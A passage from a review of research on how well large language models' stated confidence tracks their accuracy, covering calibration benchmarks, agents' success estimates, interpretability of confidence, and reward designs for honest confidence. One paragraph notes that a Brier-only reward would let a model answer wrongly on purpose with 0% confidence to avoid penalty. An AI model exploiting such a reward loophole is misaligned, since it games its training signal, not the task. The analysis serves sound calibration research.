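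Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, also studied methods that need only a model's replies, but they measured ranking as well as calibration. Models were highly overconfident when they stated their confidence. Better prompts lowered ECE considerably, but telling right answers from wrong ones remained difficult, though sampling several replies and combining them helped. No technique was consistently best, and all performed poorly on questions that required professional knowledge.

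These results are compatible. If token probabilities have an ECE of 0.30 and stated confidence has an ECE of 0.15, stated confidence has half the calibration error, but it could still be 15 points too high on average. Tian and colleagues mainly compared how well calibrated the two signals are, while Xiong and colleagues asked whether stated confidence is good enough to catch errors. Both papers describe chat models from 2023.

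### Eighty models on one test

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tested 80 models, with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from mathematics to law. The newest of these models, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, came out in April 2025.

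Tao and colleagues used a single prompt to ask each model to explain its answer briefly, express any doubt in words, choose a letter and give a confidence from 0 to 100. They took three scores from each reply: the stated number, the length-corrected token probability of the whole reply, and a second model's rating of how certain the wording sounded. They removed the stated number before the second model, Llama 4 Maverick, rated the reply.

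Averaged over all 80 models, this hedging score did best, with ECE and AUROC both about 10% better than the next-best signal's. The table gives results for seven of the models. A dash means no token probabilities were available.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, number | ECE, tokens | ECE, hedging | AUROC, number | AUROC, tokens | AUROC, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25% | 0.663 | 0.579 | 0.356 | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 |
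| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 0.320 | 0.363 | 0.299 | 0.712 | 0.572 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 84% | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.764 | 0.785 | 0.765 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 0.119 | – | 0.118 | 0.755 | – | 0.747 |
| Grok 3 | 77% | 0.081 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 0.055 | – | 0.094 | 0.776 | – | 0.741 |

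Weak and strong models differed in a way the average doesn't show. For the smallest models, hedging ranked answers much better than the stated number did, but for models with at least 75% accuracy, the two ranked answers about equally well. A developer using a strong model would therefore have gained little by paying for a second model to read the hedges.

For GPT-4.1, token probabilities had a lower ECE than stated confidence but ranked answers less well. In 2023, Tian and colleagues usually found that stated confidence had the lower ECE. The token-probability score used here covers the explanation as well as the answer, so it mostly reflects how predictable the wording was. The probability of the answer letter alone might have given a different result.

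### Why hedging looked so good in small models

Qwen3-0.6B got three quarters of the questions wrong, and its stated confidence was almost useless for telling which. Yet its hedging score had an AUROC of 0.763, higher than GPT-4.1's. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any expression of doubt. Llama 4 Maverick tended to rate such replies as very uncertain, and many of them were wrong. The score was therefore detecting malformed replies, which helps catch errors but isn't evidence that small models express doubt well.

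Llama 4 Maverick's own knowledge may also have contributed. It was given the question along with the reply, and it answered 79% of the same questions correctly when Tao and colleagues tested it as one of the 80 models. They checked its ratings on sentences about facts unavailable to it, such as whether somebody's boss owns a blue car, and it correctly rated "almost certain" above "unlikely". But this check doesn't show that its ratings are unaffected by mistakes it can detect.

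The rating method comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, who reached a much less favourable conclusion about hedging. They compared how decisive a model sounded with its intrinsic confidence. For example, a model that is equally likely to give either of two contradictory answers should hedge. Models at the time did poorly on this test. Tao and colleagues measured something different, since a model whose hedging matches its own inconsistency can still be confidently wrong about anything it has learned incorrectly.

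### Larger models and reasoning

Larger models had a lower ECE. For the Qwen3 models without reasoning, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.663 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.228 at 32 billion, while accuracy rose from 25% to 70%. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For these models, that sum is between 90% and 93% at every size. The larger models therefore seem to have stated about the same confidence as the small ones but been right more often.

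Ranking, as measured by AUROC, improved from 0.526 for the 0.6B model to 0.712 for the 8B model, but the 14B and 32B models did no better.

Reasoning had a similar effect. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-8B's ECE dropped from 0.320 to 0.073, while its accuracy rose from 59% to 84%. Its average confidence, estimated in the same way, was about 91% in both cases. Tao and colleagues write that reasoning improves uncertainty estimates without needing higher accuracy, but in their results every Qwen3 model became more accurate with reasoning. The rise in AUROC from 0.712 to 0.764 is better evidence that the uncertainty estimates improved, because AUROC doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence.

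Tao and colleagues dropped an average of 17% of replies because they could not extract an answer or a confidence, which complicates these results. Reasoning models often ran out of space before they reached an answer, probably on the harder questions. Dropping those replies would make the models look more accurate and better calibrated than they were. The largest Qwen3 model with reasoning had one of the lowest ECEs in the study, 0.025, but the paper gives its accuracy as 67% in the text and 88% in the full results. Both figures could be right if about a quarter of its replies were unusable and were counted as wrong only in the lower figure.

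Averaged over all the models, the hedging score's AUROC was more than 10% higher in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. The other two signals had the same pattern. This fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that questions requiring professional knowledge were especially hard, although health was among the better subjects here.

### Long worked answers

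MMLU-Pro's prompt asked for only a short explanation. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) covers 685,000 replies in which up to 20 open models reasoned at length about science and mathematics questions. The questions came from seven datasets, ranging from school arithmetic to the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. The replies were worked solutions with a final answer that software could check, so the results may not apply to open-ended writing such as essays.

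After each solution, the model gave the probability that its answer was correct. Most models repeated a few high numbers. Müller and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the stated probability and accuracy for any model without a separate reasoning process. Reasoning models did slightly better, most clearly OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on GPQA and on SciBench, a set of college-level problems. Müller and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference, but the developers haven't published enough detail to check.

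These results may be worse than Tao and colleagues' partly because of how the questions were asked. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, so its stated confidence applied to a single verdict, such as "option B is wrong", rather than to a choice among all the options. They also drew their conclusions largely from plots of accuracy against confidence, where a weak relationship, with an AUROC of perhaps 0.6, could look like none.

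Their best signal was how often ten replies to the same question agreed. Tao and colleagues found something similar when they compared each of Qwen3-32B's answers with ten further replies. Agreement had an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.228 and 0.689 for the model's stated confidence.

### Changing the wording

A useful confidence score shouldn't depend much on how the user asks for it. Xia and colleagues tested this in January 2026 on nine models, mostly released in 2024, with 4,000 short factual questions. After each answer, they used seven different prompts to ask the model how confident it was. The prompts varied the numerical scale, replaced "probability" with "certainty" or "confidence", or asked the model to choose from a list of phrases.

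The seven confidences for the same answer had an average standard deviation of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.05 for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, but 0.25 for OLMo 2 7B, almost as high as the 0.27 for random numbers. But even GPT-4o's confidence in its correct answer that Kiki is the frog in the children's television series *Hector's House* ranged from 5% to 95% depending on the prompt.

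Xia and colleagues also varied the answer, collecting ten for each question and grouping them by meaning. Stated confidence should stay the same when only the wording changes, and it did, with an average standard deviation of 0.007. It should also change when the meaning changes, but it hardly did. Their measure of this change was 0.065 for stated confidence, compared with 0.091 for random numbers and 0.229 for P(True). In one example, GPT-4o gave 90% confidence to the correct answer, "ovary", and 95% to an incorrect answer naming the Fallopian tube.

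A model's stated confidence seems to depend more on the question than on the particular answer, like the difficulty-based score in Xia and colleagues' simulation. It would therefore be a poor way to choose between two answers to the same question.

Stated confidence was poorly calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.384, compared with 0.262 for random numbers. The random numbers did better because they averaged 50%, which was closer to the models' accuracy than the high confidence the models usually stated. Stated confidence was better than random numbers at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.49, but P(True) reached 0.77.

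### Small models at the top of the scale

Some small models state almost the same confidence for nearly every question. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B 1,000 TriviaQA questions, using a minimal prompt that requested an answer and a percentage. The model got 57% right but gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554 on TriviaQA and 0.535 on 498 MMLU exam questions. Cacioli reports that other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters also give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

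Correcting a confidence score can't make it very useful when nearly every answer gets the top score. Of the 1,000 answers, 428 were wrong, but only 23 had a confidence below the top of the scale. Even if all 23 were wrong, rejecting them would catch only about 5% of the errors.

The model's token probabilities contained more information. The entropy of its first-token prediction had an AUROC of 0.701 on the same TriviaQA questions. Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten repeated replies, but this score counts how many of the ten were correct, so it requires the answer key and can't be used on new questions.

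The prompt and the questions probably affect how severe the problem is. In Tao and colleagues' test, the same Gemma model explained its answer before stating its confidence as a number. Its AUROC was 0.616, which is still weak, and its ECE was 0.525.

### Forecasting

When a model forecasts an event, the probability it states is its answer. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,614 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Polymarket, a prediction market. All the questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. The table shows how well the forecasts from four of the models matched the outcomes. AUROC here is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that did not.

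| Forecaster | Brier score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.723 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.655 | 0.119 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.661 | 0.111 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.633 | 0.164 |
| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.958 | 0.055 |
| 17% for every question | 0.141 | 0.5 | 0 |

The bottom row, which is not part of the study, shows a forecaster who says 17% every time. Since 83% of the questions in the test set resolved to "no", this forecaster would have had a Brier score of 0.141. All seven models did worse. Every AUROC was well above 0.5, so their forecasts did contain information about the outcomes, but overconfidence raised their Brier scores by more than this information lowered them. Platt scaling lowered Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score to 0.129 without changing the ranking of its forecasts.

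The correction from Platt scaling doesn't necessarily transfer to new questions. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, it increased Qwen3-32B's expected calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148.

The human crowd leads partly because it had access to newer information. For Polymarket questions, its forecasts come from prices recorded while the market was open, so traders could react to news that came too late for the models' training data.

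Dai and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were in their forecasts. They sorted the questions by stated confidence and checked whether the Brier score got worse as confidence fell. Lower confidence did not reliably go with larger errors. The variance between repeated forecasts was more informative about error, but it became less informative among the most uncertain questions.

One reason not to expect stated confidence to track error closely is that confidence is mainly about epistemic uncertainty, while the Brier score also includes the event's aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a model can be completely confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but that forecast always gets a Brier score of 0.25. Dai and colleagues got a better signal by training a small model on past outcomes and human forecasts to produce a distribution over each event's probability.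 The variance of that distribution rose consistently with the error.

Other AI systems forecast much better than these models did. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares professional forecasters with bots on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year before the spring 2026 round, the gap had been 20 points. But these bots are purpose-built forecasting systems, and the comparison combines the best ten, so their success doesn't show that prompting a bot's underlying model once would produce a well-calibrated probability.

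### Agents that estimate their own success

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, for example by searching for documents or giving commands in a simulated house. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had agents state at every step how likely they were to eventually succeed. As a baseline, they predicted success from the step number alone. The table gives scores for both estimates, pooled over all steps.

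| Agent and task | Success rate | ECE, stated | ECE, step number | AUROC, stated | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with a limit of 50 steps, the step number is a good predictor because successful runs tend to finish early, while failing ones continue towards the limit. The step number was much less informative on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one document, because most runs took exactly three of the six steps allowed. The stated estimate ranked HotpotQA runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

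All the agents became more overconfident as a run went on. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B's estimate was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's was 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Combining all the steps partly cancels these opposite errors, so a single ECE can understate how poorly calibrated an agent is late in a run, when a warning matters most.

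Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC of 0.293 is well below chance, so reversing its estimates would have predicted success better. In the last ten steps, its estimates were 83 points too high on average. Since an estimate can't exceed 100%, at most 17% of the runs still going could have succeeded, and the model's average estimate must have been at least 83%. Long failing runs contribute more steps to the total than short successful ones, which helps explain why high estimates were associated with failure.

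Lin and colleagues could also locate the first mistake in each ALFWorld run, because the software includes a planner that calculates how many steps remain. For Qwen3.5-9B, the first mistake came about a third of the way through the run. The model's average confidence in that action was 86%, but only 10% of the runs with a mistake succeeded. The agent often got back to where it had been before the mistake, but by then it had used too many steps.

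### Evidence on newer models

On 28 August 2026, Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most recent leading model whose stated confidence any of these studies compares with actual outcomes. It succeeded on 72% of the questions, more than Qwen2.5-32B, but was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.248 compared with 0.125. Its estimates were too high at every step, exceeding the success rate by 25 points in the early steps and 61 points in the late ones, although the late figure comes from only 13 estimates.

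Gemini's estimates were better than the step number at ranking successful runs above failed ones, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But its runs were so short and similar that the step number had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance.

Dai and Wang's study of response scales also found Gemini 3.1 Pro overconfident on ordinary questions, and GPT-5.2 somewhat less so. Jhang tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, but did not check whether their answers were correct. None of these studies therefore shows how well the late-2026 models' stated confidence tracks their errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are a reason not to assume that more accurate models are better calibrated.

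## Why stated confidence departs from accuracy, and what training changes

A model that states 95% confidence in nearly every answer may be imitating people, who write "I'm sure" far more often than "I'm 30% sure". Xiong and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024. Alternatively, the model may have internal information about its accuracy that the stated number reflects poorly, in which case training might only need to connect the two. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) notes that researchers don't agree on what stated confidence represents. Several recent studies have examined the internals of open models to find out.

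### An assessment stored just after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied when a model works out its confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the answer it had already produced, followed by a line break and a request to choose a confidence category. A language model processes text in order, so at the line break it has no information about the request. If it works out its confidence only on request, its internal state at the line break should contain no confidence signal for the researchers to change.

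Kumaran and colleagues found that the model's state at the line break contains a signal that affects its stated confidence. Shifting this state towards that of high-confidence questions raised the stated confidence, and shifting it the other way lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. The same kind of shift also worked just before the model wrote its confidence, where it was strongest in layers 30 to 35, but it had no effect at the token right after the line break. When the researchers copied the line-break state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged.

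A final test used a shorter prompt and prevented the model from reading certain earlier tokens when it wrote its confidence. Blocking the line break after the answer changed up to 21% of the confidence scores. Blocking the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. The model therefore seems to assess its answer right after finishing it, then retrieve that assessment later. But most scores didn't change even with the line break blocked, so the model probably gets the information in other ways too.

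The stored assessment is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the line-break state explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Even so, stated confidence was no better at finding errors than the answer's average token log-probability (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

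### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for information about accuracy that a model's stated confidence leaves out. They studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 50 times, with no mention of confidence, and they recorded the share of correct answers. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to predict that share. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked for that alone.

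Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular, and here it was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model is overconfident because it fails to read out information it has, rather than because it lacks that information.

A low cosine between two probes is weak evidence that their signals are separate, because probes with different weights can produce similar outputs. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each signal and found them almost as far apart as random sets. But when they defined the directions by the difference between average activations, the cosine reached 0.26, so the two signals are not completely separate.

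They also used the accuracy probe to correct the stated confidence. For each question, they shifted the model's activations by the amount that should make it match the probe's estimate. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced Mistral 7B's ECE from 0.351 to 0.033. The correction requires both the weights and graded answers, and someone with both could report the probe's estimate instead.

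### Confidence in whatever the model answered

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traces which parts of a model raise its confidence when it is wrong. Two 3-billion-parameter models answered factual questions, then gave a confidence from 0 to 99. Zhao and colleagues measured each model's preference for high numbers by comparing the logits of numbers from 70 to 99 with those of numbers from 0 to 30. They then replaced the model's wrong answer with the correct one and kept the cases where this preference dropped sharply.

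In these cases, a small set of components in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the preference. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced the preference by 74% to 79%. The ten most important components were mostly the same across different sets of questions.

Oddly, replacing a model's wrong answer with the correct one lowers its confidence. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues tried other replacements. For example, when Qwen2.5-3B said that the politician Henry Feilden was an architect, they replaced "architect" in turn with "politician" (correct), "priest" (plausible but wrong) and "board game" (unrelated). Over all the questions, the preference for high numbers fell by 8.5 with correct answers, 7.7 with plausible wrong ones and 8.7 with unrelated phrases. The components therefore seem to respond to whether the model chose the answer, and hardly at all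 to whether the answer is true.

Reducing the activity of the ten most important components lowered Llama 3.2 3B's ECE on one set of questions from 0.570 to 0.020, but Platt scaling lowered it to 0.008. Stronger intervention also removed useful information. In one case, ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.020 while the Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161, which suggests that the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

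Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) make the stronger claim in *ADVICE* that a model's stated confidence is nearly independent of its answer. They sampled up to 30 answers to each question from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and calculated the probability the model gave each confidence level after each answer. For most pairs of answers to the same question, these probabilities were almost identical. Some pairs may have been two wordings of the same answer, which would make the similarity less surprising.

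This seems to conflict with the other two studies. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's internal representation with an average one, the model's confidence fell to the lowest category. Zhao and colleagues selected cases where changing the answer had a large effect, whereas Seo and colleagues looked at all pairs and found a long tail of large differences. Seo and colleagues also used alternatives that the model itself had produced, so all of them may have been plausible answers for the model to give. The results are consistent if a model's confidence falls for an answer it would not have produced but changes little among answers it might have produced. In that case, its confidence would be of little help in choosing between two of its own guesses.

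Seo and colleagues took questions a model had answered correctly, paired each right answer with a wrong one, and trained the model to assign more confidence to the right one. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.77 on general-knowledge questions, but only from 0.51 to 0.58 on logic questions, which were not part of the training.

### Trusting an answer because it is labelled as one's own

Chat models receive a conversation with each message marked as coming from the user or the assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether this label affects a model's stated confidence. They put the same answer in either the user's message or the assistant's, then asked the model how confident it was. They did this with all four options of each multiple-choice question, so the "assistant's" answer was often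 one the model would not have chosen.

Six open models gave percentages that were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. With verbal categories such as "high" and "very high", the difference was 27 points. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points with percentages and 22 with verbal categories. Chat models often agree too readily with users, which would have produced the opposite result.

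Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This needs no access to the weights, so it works with closed models. When the model stated its confidence as a percentage, expected calibration error fell by 0.18 on average. However, three of every four answers in their main test are wrong by design, which favours any method that lowers confidence. The improvement was smaller on school mathematics problems (0.08) and on questions about common misconceptions (0.06). They do not report AUROC, so presenting the answer as the user's may lower confidence without making it better at identifying errors.

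### Rewarding an honest number

If a model has information about its accuracy that it doesn't report, training with a suitable reward might teach it to. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *q*. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the expected penalty, *p*(1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)*q*<sup>2</sup>, is smallest at *q* = *p*. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%.

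Some reasonable-looking rewards lack this property. Suppose the model gains *q* points for a right answer and loses *q* for a wrong one. Its expected reward is then *q*(2*p* − 1), so whenever *p* is above one half, the best report is 100%.

The Brier penalty alone would also leave a loophole. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer, report 0% and pay nothing. RLCR, a method from Mehul Damani and colleagues, therefore adds a point for a right answer. With *z* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

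$$R = z - (q-z)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, a model that reports *p* as its confidence scores *p*<sup>2</sup> on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability.

Developers train with this reward using reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each question, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward that is algebraically the same as RLCR's. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. Giving every answer the same 35.8% confidence would have produced a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had not only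 lowered its confidence overall but was also more confident, on average, in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

Guo and colleagues also examined how the model's prediction of the confidence score changed across layers. Before training, the model ended up favouring a high score for both right and wrong answers. After training, it gave many wrong answers a low score. They interpret this as training sharpening a structure that the pretrained model already had, an interpretation that agrees with Miao and Ungar's account.

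In a second experiment, a model was trained to write a marker whenever it was unsure during its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below 57%. The share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, so about two in five still had none.

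### When the model never tries a low number

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three reasoning models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies. They show why this slows training. If the model states confidence *i* with probability *π*<sub>*i*</sub> and that number earns an expected reward of *u*<sub>*i*</sub>, the training signal for it is

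$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where *η*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number's logit and *J* is the average reward over all the numbers. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says 95% in 99% of its replies and 30% in the rest. The signal towards 30% is then about 0.004. If the model used both numbers equally often, it would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong. With eight replies per question, there is also a 92% chance that none of them says 30%.

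The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model first answers each question 50 times. Each reply gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and 1 if the reply is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 replies are right, those 20 get a target of 0.7 and the others get 0.2. The targets still average 0.4, the true success rate. The training set contains equal numbers of replies for each target, so the model practises using the whole scale. It learns confidence from all the replies but reasoning only from the correct ones.

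The table gives average results for Qwen3-8B, which trained only on mathematics, on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
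| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT also improved ECE and AUROC for the four other reinforcement-learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. They argue that without it, RLCR lowers ECE but does not teach the model to tell right answers from wrong ones, because AUROC did not rise during their training run. In their benchmark results, however, RLCR alone raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.719 to 0.824. A narrow starting range therefore seems to limit what the model can learn from the reward without preventing learning altogether. On the other questions, even the combined method had an ECE of 0.182, more than twice its ECE on mathematics.

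### What a model learns when it learns to predict its accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, offer an explanation for why this training transfers poorly. They added an adapter and a probe to each of ten open models and trained it to predict its own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering. The target was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. On topics held out from training, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Before training, the correlation for stated confidence was 0.04, but the comparison is not exact because the trained predictions came from a probe, not the model's text.

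To find out what the predictions were tracking, Yax and colleagues then compared accuracy with answer consistency, which is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads it evenly. The two differ most when the model is reliably wrong. If it gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

On medical questions, the predictions for Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and they were far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The difference seems to arise because the arithmetic test problems closely resembled those in training, while the medical test covered separate specialties. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science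 or medical questions, their predictions also followed consistency.

Within the datasets, too, the further a question was in meaning from the training questions, the more closely the prediction matched consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Models also learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can use its internal state to judge how consistent its answer to any question would be, but must learn from examples which topics it tends to get wrong. That state may look the same whether a consistent answer is right or wrong. If so, training a model to report its confidence honestly would help least with confident mistakes on unfamiliar topics, where users most need a warning. The experiment covered only fairly small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models may do better.

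### Does post-training help or harm?

Post-training turns a pretrained text predictor into a chat assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after post-training, using the same multiple-choice questions. The average expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' answer probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.19, or to 0.22 with the chat format. The average ECE of their stated percentages rose from 0.39 to 0.55, or to 0.61 with the chat format. Post-training made both the probabilities and the stated percentages less calibrated, but the stated percentages were already poorly calibrated in the pretrained models.

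*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that the reward models used in post-training tend to prefer confident replies whether or not they are correct, which is one explanation for why stated confidence departs from accuracy. The information about accuracy may survive post-training, since Miao and Ungar found that activation changes taken from pretrained models still raised and lowered the stated confidence of the chat versions.

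The results that seem to contradict this come from training with different rewards. A reward for sounding good to people can favour overconfidence. A reward for correctness alone does not depend on the stated confidence, and in the table above it slightly improved calibration on mathematics but worsened it on other questions. RLCR's reward improved calibration on both. RLCR and Guo and colleagues' method are also forms of post-training, so the effect of post-training on calibration depends on which behaviour it rewards.

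Findings also conflict on whether reasoning improves stated confidence. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) cites three papers in which reasoning gave more precise confidence on hard tasks, and AUROC rose when Tao and colleagues turned reasoning on for Qwen3-8B. But Miao and Ungar report a "reasoning contamination effect". When they asked Qwen2.5-7B to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the directions for accuracy and confidence were opposed, with a cosine of −0.63.

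That name is probably too strong. Their prompt asked for the confidence first and the solution second, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The reversal therefore can't result from reasoning the model had already done. It may come from preparing for two tasks at once, and it is weak evidence about a model that reasons first and rates its answer afterwards. A direct test would be to ask the same model for its confidence before and after it reasons, and compare how well each number ranks the same answers.

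## Estimating epistemic uncertainty without access to the weights

A user of a closed model can't draw and compare posterior samples, but can still change other things, such as the wording of the question or the instructions, and see whether the answer changes. How much the user can learn about missing knowledge this way depends on what they change.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

The simplest method is to ask the question several times, each in a new conversation, and measure sampling agreement, usually as the share of replies that give the most common answer. If six of ten replies name the Poprad, three the Hornád and one the Váh, agreement is 0.6.

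Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers. One collects several replies to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the entropy of the groups' shares of the replies. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024 to detect made-up answers.

The ten replies above have a semantic entropy of 1.3 bits. Without the grouping, ten different wordings would have an entropy of 3.3 bits even if they all named the same river.

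The original method uses a small model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, and groups two replies together if each implies the other. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, got better groups by using a large language model instead. They also tested semantic entropy for finding GPT-3.5's errors, using 200 questions from each of two sets. On school mathematics, its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.58 for stated confidence. On factual questions that people had typed into a search engine, its AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence.

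Both scores measure the spread of one fixed model's answers. A model asked to name a prime below ten might give 2, 3, 5 and 7 equally often. Agreement is then 25% and semantic entropy is 2 bits, although every answer is correct. If the model has wrongly learned that Kežmarok lies on the Hornád, it may name that river ten times out of ten, with 100% agreement and zero entropy. Sampling a thousand answers would only measure the same spread more precisely.

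*Semantic Energy* (2025) gives an example in which a model gives the same wrong answer to a question five times, so semantic entropy is zero. The paper concludes that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty. This conclusion is too strong, because missing knowledge can also make a model's answers vary. Semantic entropy is better described as an estimate of one model's total uncertainty.

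One way to isolate the epistemic part is to give the model more information and see whether the spread of its answers shrinks. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) computes semantic entropy before and after a model reads new evidence, and uses the drop as a training reward for finding useful evidence. However, a document that names the wrong river for Kežmarok would reduce the entropy just as well, and if a model always gives the same wrong answer, its entropy is already zero and cannot drop.

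### Clarifying the question

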